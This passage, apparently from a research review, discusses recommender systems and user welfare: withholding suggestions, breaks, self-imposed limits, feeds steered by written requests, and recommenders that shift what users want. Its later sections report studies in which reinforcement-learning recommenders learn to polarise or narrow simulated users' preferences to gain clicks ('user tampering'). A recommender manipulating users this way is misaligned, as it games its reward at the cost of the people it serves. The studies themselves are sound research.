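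The method is also meant for services where people pick one thing to watch, such as YouTube or Netflix. On a feed such as X's, seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it, so there is little choice for the model to describe.

### When the best recommendation is none

Recommending nothing has been tested in more detail in travel, where a bad suggestion wastes a trip. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* defines the value of an outing as the benefit of the activity minus the cost of getting there, and considers two rules for withholding suggestions. One allows a suggestion only if the probability that the outing will be worth the trip exceeds a threshold. The other allows it only if the expected regret, meaning the loss compared with a better alternative, is small enough. If no candidate meets either condition, the system recommends nothing and the person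 chooses for herself.

The researchers simulated 250 people in an artificial city for 60 days while the system learned from feedback, then compared the results on the last day.

| Recommender | Average value of a leisure trip | People worse off than without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | – |
| Standard | 0.089 | 39.7% |
| At least 30% chance of a worthwhile trip | 0.214 | 31.4% |
| At least 60% chance | 0.231 | 32.2% |
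| Limit on expected regret | 0.242 | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of tastes | 0.377 | 27.8% |

The regret rule closed about half the gap between the standard recommender and one with perfect knowledge of people's tastes. It reduced the share of people harmed by about a fifth. A stricter threshold isn't always safer, because withholding a recommendation helps only if people choose well on their own. With a required probability of 90%, the system never recommended anything, and people lost the benefit of its good suggestions. Simulated people who carefully maximised value were worse off on average with the standard recommender than with none, while the rules for withholding recommendations left every type of decision-maker better off.

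The two rules differ on evenings when Beth would otherwise study. The first rule allows the popular science documentary because it is worth something, but a strict regret rule rejects it because studying is worth more. The researchers describe the regret rule as comparing the suggestion with what the person would have chosen, but their formula compares it with the best activity available. For Luis these are usually the same. Beth, however, may be about to gamble when the best available activity is studying. The formula would then count the documentary as a loss of 4 and withhold it, and she would gamble. A rule for people with little self-control therefore has to compare the suggestion with what they would otherwise do.

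### Breaks for some, and a reminder that backfired

An app can also interrupt. The breaks that Saig and Rosenfeld propose are personal, since their method predicts who would gain from them. In their model, use dies away at a rate α when nothing sustains it, while good recommendations strengthen it at a rate β as long as the user is still interested. Because breaks restore her interest, engagement is highest when the share of recommendations replaced with breaks is

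1 − 2α/β, or none if this is negative

Someone with α = 1 and β = 2.5 should get a break 20% of the time, and someone with β = 1.5 should never get one. In the tests on film ratings, personal schedules raised long-term engagement by 5.98% compared with no breaks. A single rule for everybody, which suggested a break whenever use passed a certain level, raised it by 5.74%. But the researchers had picked that level with hindsight, and a slightly lower one lowered engagement. For these simulated users, at least, personalisation therefore added little to a well-chosen general rule. A schedule that keeps Beth coming back for years could score well on engagement and still be bad for her.

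Real users may respond to an interruption in ways that no simulation includes. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a sleep campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In 2022, 28 celebrities recorded friendly videos, each under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. For a random tenth of users, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had been shown one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

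Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher, although the platform had long since stopped promoting the reminders. Only about 18% of the first group had received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second, so the effect on people who received one must have been much larger.

Luo and colleagues think the reminders accidentally gave the recommender evidence that some people liked celebrities, and that it adjusted their feeds accordingly. Games, anime and sports, which appeal to similar viewers, also gained a larger share of recommendations, while books and current affairs lost some. The explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. In the first group, celebrity entertainment gained on average about one extra video per person every three weeks, which is very little compared with the rise in use. Staying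 up later could itself have changed what people watched.

Whatever the mechanism, the reminder was a video, like the content in the feed. In the session model, a break helps because it isn't tempting in itself, but a video of a famous actor speaking warmly to the camera is. It would be safer to show a plain screen and to exclude people's responses to reminders from the recommender's training data.

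### Limits that people set for themselves

A commitment device, such as a time limit that locks an app, lets people restrict their own later choices. Offering one avoids much of the difficulty of estimating c, because people who expect to give in can use it and others can ignore it. When Allcott and colleagues offered limits to smartphone users, 89% used them.

Fewer people may use limits when no researcher guides them through the process. *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing* (Acland and Chow, 2018) offered optional limits to players of an online game, and about 25% used them. Most of these people had been playing longer and more often than the other players, which suggests that the limits attracted the people who needed them. Across all players offered the limits, sessions became 2.8% shorter and 6.1% less frequent, but people kept playing the game for 5.5% more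 weeks. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of 9% less play per week and 4% less in total, so the company lost less playing time than the weekly figure suggests.

There is also some evidence that people will pay for control. In *The impact of behavioral design and users' choice on smartphone app usage*, Timko and Adena (2026) found that design features meant to influence behaviour doubled the time people spent on an app. When users could easily adjust these features, they spent less time on the app and were willing to pay more for it.

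Commitment works badly for people who know they have a self-control problem but underestimate it. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered low-income bank clients an account that let them choose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Savings rose considerably on average, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money. A possible reason is that they had set the penalty too low. Suppose Beth agrees to pay $1 whenever she watches videos after eleven, and one more video is worth $3 to her at the time. She will watch and pay, which leaves her worse off than if she had made no commitment. A $5 penalty would have stopped her, and she would have paid nothing. A lock on an app carries less risk than a fine, because someone who overrides it is no worse off than she would have been without it.

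The outside option matters here too. In *From Distraction to Dedication*, Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell studied an app that rewarded university students for leaving their phones alone in class. Students who used it concentrated better and attended more, but there were signs that they studied less outside class. Measuring only phone use in lectures would have missed this.

Anwar and colleagues suggest that users could choose at the start between an enrichment-based recommender and one that maximises engagement. That choice would itself be a commitment device. They predict that people would always choose the enrichment-based recommender, because it serves the self that makes the choice. This is doubtful, since three quarters of the game players took no limits when offered them. Some of those players would not have needed limits, though others may have needed them without knowing it.

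### The same protection for everyone?

For people who don't ask for help, a company or regulator has to choose between one rule for everyone and a separate rule for each person. A uniform time limit works poorly because self-control problems vary widely from person to person. Allcott and colleagues attribute an average of 48 minutes of use a day to these problems. Cutting everyone's use by that amount would remove at least 38 minutes of wanted use for each person who overuses by less than 10 minutes, and leave at least 52 minutes of unwanted use for each person who overuses by more than 100.

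Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a test for such rules, which they called asymmetric paternalism. A rule passes if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and does little or no harm to people who don't. If a share p of people err and each gains B, while each of the others loses C, the total gains exceed the total losses when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. The test is stricter than this comparison because it also requires C to be small.

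Removing the cat video seems to pass if we consider only Beth and Luis. Beth would get 5 from popular science instead of 1 from the cats, and Luis wouldn't notice. But Karim gives in as easily as Beth, and a light video is worth 7 to him because he needs rest after ten hours in the warehouse. He would also end up with popular science, and lose 2. Suppose that out of 100 users, 10 are like Beth, 30 like Karim and 60 like Luis, and that each has only the dull television programme as an alternative.

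| What the app does with the cat video | Users like Beth | Users like Karim | Users like Luis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes it for everyone | +40 | −60 | 0 | −20 |
| Removes it for those it judges to be like Beth, and is right 80% of the time | +32 | −12 | 0 | +20 |
| Puts it one tap away for everyone | +40 | −3 | 0 | +37 |

Personalized removal is worthwhile here only if the app is right more than 60% of the time. Viewing records alone won't make it that accurate, because Beth and Karim both pick the cat video from the same list.

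The last row shows what happens if an extra tap lowers the video's temptation from 9 to 5 and is a nuisance worth 0.1 to anyone who makes it. Beth's score for the cat video falls to 4, just below popular science, so she watches popular science instead. Karim's falls to 5.5, which is still high enough that he taps. The tap stops Beth but not Karim because he has a better reason to watch the video, and the app doesn't need to tell them apart.

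The obstacle has to be the right size. If the temptation stayed above about 5.3, Beth would tap too, and if it fell below 3.3, Karim would give up. Real users vary far more than these three, so any fixed obstacle will be too weak for some and too strong for others. The obstacle should also be visible, such as a row labelled "light videos", so that Karim can find them. Someone like Karim who finds the label a nuisance could turn it off permanently, preferably on a Sunday afternoon.

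## Can users correct a recommender by saying what they want?

An app that can't distinguish Karim from Beth could let them correct its recommendations. Many people already try to do this through their behaviour. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, mention users who like videos, search for topics or rewatch clips to get more of the same. This is hard work and requires self-control, and a lack of self-control may be what spoiled their feeds.

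### Correcting a feed by turning things down

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, by Ali Shirali, models what it takes to correct a feed through behaviour alone. An app offers one video at a time. The user's System 2 decides whether to watch it, and System 1 then decides for how long. The algorithm offers whatever will bring the most viewing time, given how users respond. System 2 can therefore influence the feed somewhat by adopting a policy of turning down certain videos, because the algorithm will adapt.

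Suppose a tempting video keeps Nina watching for 10 minutes on average, and a video she values more keeps her watching for 4. If she watches everything, the algorithm maximizes viewing time by offering only tempting videos. If she watches every valued video but only 40% of the tempting ones, each tempting video offered brings 4 minutes on average, the same as a valued one. She therefore has to refuse more than 60% of tempting videos before the valued ones bring the app more viewing time. If tempting videos kept her watching for 20 minutes, she would have to refuse more than 80%.

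Other users can make Nina's task harder. At the start of a session, the algorithm doesn't know what she wants, so it relies on how users in general behave. Suppose the other users prefer tempting videos and watch whatever they are offered, and the algorithm looks only one video ahead.

| Share of users who want what Nina wants | Tempting videos they must refuse to get a valued one first |
|---|---|
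| 100% | 60% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 70% | 86% |
| 60% | 100% |
| Less than 60% | Refusing doesn't change the first video |

If people like Nina are a minority, she gets a tempting video first whatever she does. Refusing it sets her apart from the users who watch everything, and the algorithm then offers her valued videos. Say a tempting video is worth 4 to her and a valued one 5. Refusing costs her 4 now and gains her 1 on every later video, so it pays only if she is planning for more than five videos, including the one she refused. In general:

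critical horizon = value of a valued video / (value of a valued video − value of a tempting one)

Shirali calls this horizon the burden of alignment. In Shirali's model, users discount later videos instead of counting a fixed number, but the threshold is the same. If the tempting video were worth 4.5, Nina would have to plan for more than ten videos. A user who doesn't look that far ahead will watch everything, and the app will keep offering her tempting videos.

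An extra button can reduce how much Nina has to give up. Suppose she can click it to show that she doesn't want a video, at an effort worth 0.1 to her. Her clicks identify what kind of user she is, so she no longer has to refuse every tempting video. She can watch up to 40% of them, which reduces her initial sacrifice from 4 to 2.5 and the critical horizon from 5 to 3.5. She still has to refuse the other 60%. If she didn't, the algorithm would offer her tempting videos even though her clicks had shown what she wanted, because those videos would still bring more viewing time.

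In the model, System 2 fully controls what a user starts watching. Beth can't resist the cat video, so a policy of refusing cat videos wouldn't help her. The model also assumes that users know what each kind of video is worth to them, and that the algorithm knows exactly how each kind of user behaves. It shows that correcting a feed through behaviour can require sacrifices even from people who are good at it.

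### A request as one more weight

Instructions in words could spare Nina the refusals, if the company builds its ranking to take account of them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, propose adding one term to the usual weighted sum:

score = usual score + w × (how well the item fits the request)

In the invented example of Nina's news app, the celebrity scandal scored 0.64 and the finance guide 0.49. Suppose she types "more money advice", and the fit with her request is 0 for the scandal and 0.9 for the guide. The guide moves into first place if the weight w is above about 0.17. Below that, the scandal stays at the top of her front page even though the app accepted her request. The company would normally choose w, though Carroll and colleagues note that it could let users choose.

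Having a language model judge billions of items whenever someone types a request would be far too slow, so the researchers had one rate how well films fitted a wide range of invented requests. They used 220,000 of these examples to train a faster model, which represents requests and films as lists of numbers and compares them. A company can prepare the films' numbers in advance, so each new request needs only one short computation by a language model. This makes the method fast enough for candidate generation, where a request can add items to the pool that Nina's history would never have added.

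The researchers then tested the method with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each spent eight minutes looking for films using filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes using the filters plus requests in words. With requests, they rated their control over the recommendations at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.4 with filters alone, and their satisfaction at 5.7, compared with 4.9. They had already seen 5% of the suggested films, compared with 15%. The share of suggestions they marked as interesting barely changed.

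Those 16 minutes were more like a search than an evening with a feed, because people had come to look for films and the study ended before they watched any. The researchers also combined two rankings, one by request and one by taste, with w set at 0.995. If w was the request ranking's share of a total weight of 1, a difference of 1,000 places in the taste ranking counted for about as much as five places in the request ranking. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a request has to be weighed against a long record of clicks.

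### Wants that are hard to put into words

*BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for the social network Bluesky that builds feeds from users' instructions instead of their clicks, so the two don't compete. Users describe the feed they want in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into two lists that users can edit, one of sources and one of things to include or avoid, and then scores posts against these lists. Users also choose how much relevance, recency and popularity should count.

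Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Independent raters judged 70% of a sample of posts relevant to the users' written instructions and thought 7% should have been excluded. One participant was glad to like or reply to posts without worrying about the effect on the feed. Another, who had felt obliged to follow certain colleagues, no longer had to read their posts. In Shirali's model, every choice to watch is also a signal to the algorithm. Written instructions let users tell the algorithm what they want separately from choosing what to watch.

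Participants had different views on whether the effort was worthwhile. Four worked on their feeds and thought the effort was worthwhile, while five were content with their first attempt and changed little. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and stopped using it or built another. One participant who was very happy with the results still wanted to "continue to be lazy" and suggested a hybrid that would also learn from behaviour.

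Some people found it hard to write down what they wanted. One couldn't describe their sense of humour. Another wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to say so when the people living through it couldn't tune it out. An app that relies only on written instructions would miss both wishes, although these people's scrolling might reveal them.

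#### Asking more questions

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, called this difficulty an articulation gap and tried to close it with an interview. They asked 400 Americans to describe a feed they would like. Half then answered a language model's questions about what the feed was for, which topics it should cover and how the posts should be written. The other half read brief guidance on the same points and wrote a new description. Everyone then compared the feeds built from their first and second descriptions.

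| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| After written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Interviews helped when people had left out something that seemed obvious to them. One participant asked for sports news and got mostly soccer. When the interviewer asked which sports, the participant named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts, and the second feed was much better. Interviewed participants approved of 56% of the posts in their second feed, compared with 50% in their first.

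Precise instructions can also make a feed worse. Some people found the second feed repetitive, and a *Star Wars* fan got posts that had nothing to do with *Star Wars*. The posts came from a fixed collection of 20,000, and few of those can have matched everything the fan asked for. A larger collection would help, as would warning users when few posts fit their description.

The interview also seems to have changed what people wanted. Everyone wrote their first description before the groups separated, but interviewed participants gave lower ratings to posts from their first feed. The odds of a higher rating were 1.36 times as great in the group that only read the guidance. The researchers suggest that the interview made people more exacting by getting them to think about what they wanted. But participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and some pasted them into their answers,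 so the interviewer may have supplied some of the preferences they expressed.

If the interview that shaped the second feed also changed the standard by which people judged it, that feed had an unfair advantage. Asking the same people to rate the posts again a month later would show whether the new standard lasted. The interview can still be useful, since a good question can help someone form a reflective preference, but whoever writes the questions has some influence over the answers.

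### Ranking by values

People can answer questions about their values without imagining the posts they might see. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) ranked posts by 19 basic values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and each user had a weight between −1 and 1 for every value. If Nina's weights are 1 for caring and −0.5 for achievement, a post that scores 6 for caring and 4 for achievement gets (1 × 6) + (−0.5 × 4) = 4.

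In the first experiment, 141 users of X answered a 57-item questionnaire about their values. The researchers re-ranked posts from each person's own feed by one of that person's highest-rated values, and showed the result beside X's ranking. Participants correctly identified the re-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people used sliders to choose the weights for the values. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. Extra sliders therefore give people more control but make it harder for them to tell whether the feed matches their choices.

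Both experiments tested whether people could recognise a feed, not whether they were better off with it. Among participants who could adjust all 19 sliders, the new order of posts was almost unrelated to X's order, with an average correlation of 0.06. The sliders therefore changed the order a lot, but a random shuffle would also produce a correlation near zero.

It is also unclear whether a feed should reflect its user's values so directly. Participants' slider settings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with their questionnaire answers. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, but someone can also value security without wanting to read about crime every day.

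### Requests that people forget they made

People who have set up a feed often don't return to the settings, while their clicks keep influencing the recommender and what they want changes. Barua and colleagues built Compass, a browser extension for YouTube's short videos, to address both problems by asking people what they want while they scroll.

A user tells Compass what she wants to see more of or avoid. When the program can't determine whether a video fits, it immediately prompts her for an answer. If she dislikes a video after watching several similar ones, it may suggest that she avoid that kind. When fewer than 6% of her videos over the past 48 hours match a request for more of something, Compass opens a background tab, searches for matching videos, and plays and likes them on her behalf. If YouTube's recommendations don't change enough in response, Compass inserts matching videos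 into her feed.

In effect, Compass does the work that Shirali's users have to do themselves. It translates an instruction into behaviour, because the recommender responds to behaviour. As a side effect, YouTube's records will contain likes that no person gave. An independent agent that chose the videos itself would go further.

The researchers compared eight people who used Compass with seven who used a simpler version. The simpler version also generated things to watch when someone first made a request, but the user then had to open a separate page to change or repeat that request. Participants used their version for up to five half-hour sessions over 10 days.

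| Average per person | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Videos matching a request for more | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Times the person refined a request | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Rounds of simulated viewing | 21.5 | 5.9 |

The seven people with the simpler version made one refinement in total, and one person forgot the program existed. They were being paid $80 to take part in the study, so ordinary users would probably neglect a separate settings page at least as much. The researchers found no significant difference in how well the two versions kept out unwanted videos, probably because both filtered them automatically.

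The sample was small and came from a university, and people rated their time only slightly better spent with Compass, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of their requests were about topics, and few mentioned pace or compulsive use. Beth could get plenty of the astronomy she asked for and still watch four more videos than she wanted.

### When clicks contradict instructions

Platforms have offered buttons such as "not interested" for years. Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use such controls and that the controls often don't work. People might use them more if they worked better. Two Bonsai users complained that asking Twitter or Bluesky for less of something had made no difference, but a third said that "not interested" worked well on Twitter.

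Only a small fraction of users build a feed even where a platform allows it, according to Barua and colleagues. This doesn't prove that people are happy with the feed they have, because many may want a different feed without wanting to build one. Popowski and colleagues report that Bluesky has tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users.

On October 13, 2026, Meta announced controls called Your Algorithm for Facebook. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that people can add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide for marketers, adds that people who tap "Interested" or "Not interested" may get follow-up questions, which they can answer in their own words. Meta says its recommendations can respond within the same session. If they do, people can at least see whether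 the control works.

Language models interpret these answers alongside viewing and other engagement. Postoria notes that Meta has published no formula for weighting these signals, so nobody outside the company can say how much a user's request counts relative to what that user does next.

The weight matters because Nina will keep clicking on gossip. Suppose her news app gives her request for money advice a weight of 0.3. The finance guide then scores 0.76 and ranks above the scandal, which scores 0.64. Over the next few weeks, she clicks on gossip whenever she sees it, and her predicted chance of clicking on a scandal story goes from 0.30 to 0.60. The scandal's score rises to 0.94 and it returns to first place, although she never withdrew her request. To keep the guide on top, the app would have needed a weight above 0.5.

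If a user asks for pension articles but clicks on other things, her clicks may be the lapses she wanted the request to prevent. Or she may have read the one pension article she needed and lost interest in the subject. An app that always followed her clicks would ignore her in the first case, but one that always followed her request would gradually fill her feed with topics she no longer wanted. People in the Compass study asked for things like New York restaurants and Champions League football, which they may have wanted for only a few weeks.

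When Nina's request doesn't match what she opens, the app could ask her about it. Compass does something similar by periodically showing people how many videos each request has brought them, so that they can revise it. Nina's app could tell her that she asked for money advice in May and has since opened two of the thirty guides it showed her, then let her keep, change or drop the request. Her answer would still be only a stated preference, but she would give it knowing how few of the guides she had opened.

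## What if recommendations change what users want?

Nina may have stopped opening pension guides because of what her news app showed her over those weeks. During that time, the app doubled its estimate of how likely she was to click on a scandal story. The estimate may have risen only because the app had more data on a taste she always had. But weeks of gossip may also have made her like it more, in which case the recommendations caused a preference shift. If recommendations can do that, a system can get a better score by changing Nina's preferences instead of choosing better articles.

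### Why changing the reader can pay

Suppose the app recommends one political article today and one tomorrow, and its score is the number of clicks. Nina clicks on 40% of balanced reports and 30% of angry columns. Seeing an angry column today makes her angrier, which raises her chance of clicking on another one tomorrow to 60%.

A system that maximises each day's clicks separately shows her the report on both days, for an expected 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 clicks. A system that maximises clicks over both days shows her the column twice, for an expected 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 clicks. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the system having a concept of anger, as long as sequences starting with an angry column have more clicks in its records.

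Systems that plan over many steps usually use reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program by trial and error to increase its total reward over a series of actions. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) notes that major platforms such as Facebook have begun to use this method.

Some preferences are also easier to serve than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a platform may have more content for some tastes, and that a strong taste can bring more engagement than a mild one. Predictable people are easier to serve too. Suppose Nina wants to read about one of five subjects each morning, and the app can't tell which. A single recommendation will be right one morning in five. If she comes to care about only one subject, the app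 can be right every morning, so a system that plans ahead can gain by narrowing her interests.

A system that looks one step ahead won't accept fewer clicks today to change Nina, but it can still change her by accident. If she already clicked on 41% of angry columns, it would show her one to get a click today. She would be just as angry tomorrow, and it would show her another.

### Two simulations

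Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for changing someone's opinions or tastes as a way to get more engagement later. Their test compares the real system with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what people want. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real system is exploiting user tampering. By this test, the app that plans over two days tampers with Nina and the one-step app does not, although both make her angrier.

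In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a program recommended 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five simulated users, a strong left-winger, clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Posts from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can harden people's opinions.

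The program tracked only how many posts from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked. With left-wing users, it mostly tried centrist and left-wing posts in the first quarter of the series, which revealed what kind of user it had. It then showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked, and switched to left-wing ones for the second half. With right-wing users it did the reverse. The centrist user's opinions were fixed in the simulation, and the program mostly showed that user the posts they already preferred.

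Rough arithmetic shows why this increased clicks. Suppose each right-wing post makes the strong left-winger a tenth more likely to click on left-wing posts. Thirty left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks. If seven right-wing posts came first, they would bring fewer than one click but would raise the chance of a click on each left-wing post to the limit of 75%, so the remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, would bring about 17 clicks.

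A much cruder rule, which chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with the most successful one, got a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced tampering when another approach did about as well. But the crude rule also changed users' opinions, because about a third of its random posts came from the opposing side. The comparison therefore can't show how much engagement a company would lose by leaving its users' opinions alone.

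#### A penalty for unfamiliar changes

Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. The users drifted towards whatever preferences their feed made convenient, and they became more predictable at certain points on the circle. A recommender trained over many steps moved most users' preferences to one point. A one-step recommender had a weaker form of the same effect.

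The researchers did not try to define a bad change. Instead, they named a few changes they were fairly willing to trust, which they called safe shifts, and penalised the recommender for departing from them. One safe shift was no change at all. The other was however the user would have changed with a random feed, a rough substitute for having no recommender. In effect, the recommender then maximised the sum of three things:

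score = engagement given what she wants now + engagement given what she wanted at the start + engagement given what she would want after a random feed

This formula gives a low score to an angry column that appeals to Nina now if it would have put her off a month ago and would also have put her off after a month of seeing random articles.

| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by starting preferences | Judged by random-feed preferences |
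|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Many steps ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Many steps ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

With the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got about 30% less engagement than it had without it, and slightly less than the one-step recommender. The penalised recommender scored high in the last two columns, as expected, because it had trained on exactly those measures. Those scores don't show that a real user would be better off.

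More encouragingly, the method still worked when the researchers hid the users' true preferences from it. They trained a model on records of past recommendations and choices, then used it to predict how people would change under a new recommender. A company could run such a check before releasing a system, but it would have to assume a rule for how people's wants lead to their choices, and it couldn't infer that rule from behaviour alone.

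Both simulations used artificial users whom a recommender could change to increase its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans built polarisation into theirs, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a system's incentive to manipulate users would lead it to do so. The results show that ordinary training can teach a recommender to change users when this increases its reward, but not how often this would work with real people.

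#### Habits that build up

Recommendations can also change what someone does without changing her mind. In the simulation by Livella and colleagues, users combine planning with habit:

value of an action = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

The planned value comes from thinking through the consequences, and the habitual value from how rewarding the action has been before. Suppose Beth and Luis both have to get up early, so opening a video app at midnight has a planned value of −1 for each of them, while going to bed is worth 0. At first neither has a habit, so both go to bed. After months of enjoyable recommendations, the habitual value of opening the app reaches 3. If β is 0.8 for Luis, the app is now worth −0.2 to him and he still goes to bed. If β is 0.5 for Beth, it is worth 1 to her and she opens it, though she still thinks it is just as bad an idea.

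Livella and colleagues proposed a system that pairs two modules. The engagement module gains a point whenever a user accepts a recommendation. The other gains a point when the user stays away and loses one when a session runs long. In simulations, many users eventually left the platform altogether. Moderate use was more stable when both modules learned from every interaction, or when the engagement module learned more slowly, so that the other had time to adapt.

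### Evidence from real people

Some of the clearest evidence is about habits. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, researchers paid people to use social media less, and they were still using it less several weeks after the payments stopped.

Recommendations can also change opinions. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, turning on the algorithmic feed changed people's political priorities and their views of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). By contrast, Bocconi University notes that turning off Facebook's algorithm during the 2020 election had no measurable effect on political attitudes. Both results make sense if a feed's influence continues after it is turned off, as it did on X through the accounts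 people had followed. The University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may shift quickly, while political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes Liang and Willemsen's six-week study of Spotify users. Nudges led people to explore more. This effect faded, but some change in their listening profiles remained.

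A change in behaviour doesn't prove a change in preferences. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. When recommenders learned from behaviour that earlier recommendations had influenced, users came to behave more alike without getting more value from what they chose. Someone who saw only the viewing records could easily have concluded that the users' tastes had converged.

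The sleep reminders that kept people up later may not have changed anyone's tastes either, since Luo and colleagues attribute the effect to people's existing liking for celebrities.

None of these studies tested whether a recommender had learned to change people's tastes to increase later engagement. Researchers could test this by giving one group a recommender that plans over a single step and a similar group one that plans over many, then comparing how each group's tastes outside the feed change from before to after.

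### Which version of a person should count?

A company that could measure preference shifts would still have to decide which ones to allow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways to decide. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that is worth 100. If the system stops showing them, he goes back to his old views.

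Suppose the system makes three recommendations and that showing Bob nothing is worth 0.

| Whose evaluation counts | Value of three conspiracy videos | Does the system show them? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Yes |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | Yes |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | No |
| Bob's as he would have become without the system | −300 | No |
| Bob's at each moment, but the system may not change him | Not allowed | No |
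| Bob's at each moment, looking one step ahead | −100 for the first video | No |
| One version of Bob that someone has declared correct | −300 or 300 | Depends on the version |
| Every possible Bob's, each with a veto | The original Bob objects | No |

The rules that protect Bob from conspiracy videos can also block changes that seem good. Suppose Omar can't stand jazz but would love it after one album, and his case has the same numbers as Bob's. Every rule that protects Bob also keeps jazz from Omar, except the one that lets somebody choose which version of each man is correct. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, too, a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem welcome.

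A recommender that maximises engagement over many steps is roughly **serving people as they are at each moment**. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that if a permanent change in someone raises the average reward, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause it. For example, if a change lowers reward by 100 at first but adds 0.1 per recommendation, the gains make up for the loss after 1,000 recommendations.

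**Serving the later person** is even more permissive. It would justify converting Bob with a single video, because he would approve of the change afterwards.

**Serving the initial person** makes sense when someone asks for it. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him one, and would draw him back to conspiracy theories if he changed his mind. Serving someone's initial preferences also doesn't always preserve them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him miserable.

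If the system bases decisions on what people would have wanted without it, their preferences can still change. It could recommend jazz to Omar if he would have come to like it anyway, but it could never introduce him to something he would otherwise have missed. Forbidding the system to change his preferences at all is stricter still, and in most of the researchers' examples, the only policy this rule allowed was to do nothing.

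A recommender that plans only one step ahead handles clickbait badly because it counts the click but not the later loss of trust. Planning further ahead would account for that loss, which is partly why YouTube explored it. But a longer planning horizon also gives a system more ways to change users and more time to benefit from those changes, so no horizon is safe in every case.

Researchers declare one version correct when they correct for a known bias, as Evans and colleagues did for present bias. This can work well if they choose the right version, but they can't leave that choice to the system.

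Carroll and colleagues themselves propose the rule with the veto, under which the system may change someone only if no version of that person would rate the result worse than if the system had done nothing. The system could give Omar his jazz only if he found the first album no worse than what he would otherwise have played, however much he would love the next hundred. They accept that this rule may often leave inaction as the only option, and suggest that people should then ask whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that influence is unavoidable and often natural, so a rule that keeps recommending inaction is little help.

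### Letting people say how they want to change

Omar might like to become someone who enjoys jazz, a possible difference from Bob that the numbers leave out. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that any account of acceptable preference change needs to include such second-order desires, which they call meta-preferences. They also include preferences about how the change happens, which they call preference-change preferences. For example, Omar may be glad to acquire the taste if the app suggests an album a week with notes on what to listen for, but object if it quietly removes all other music.

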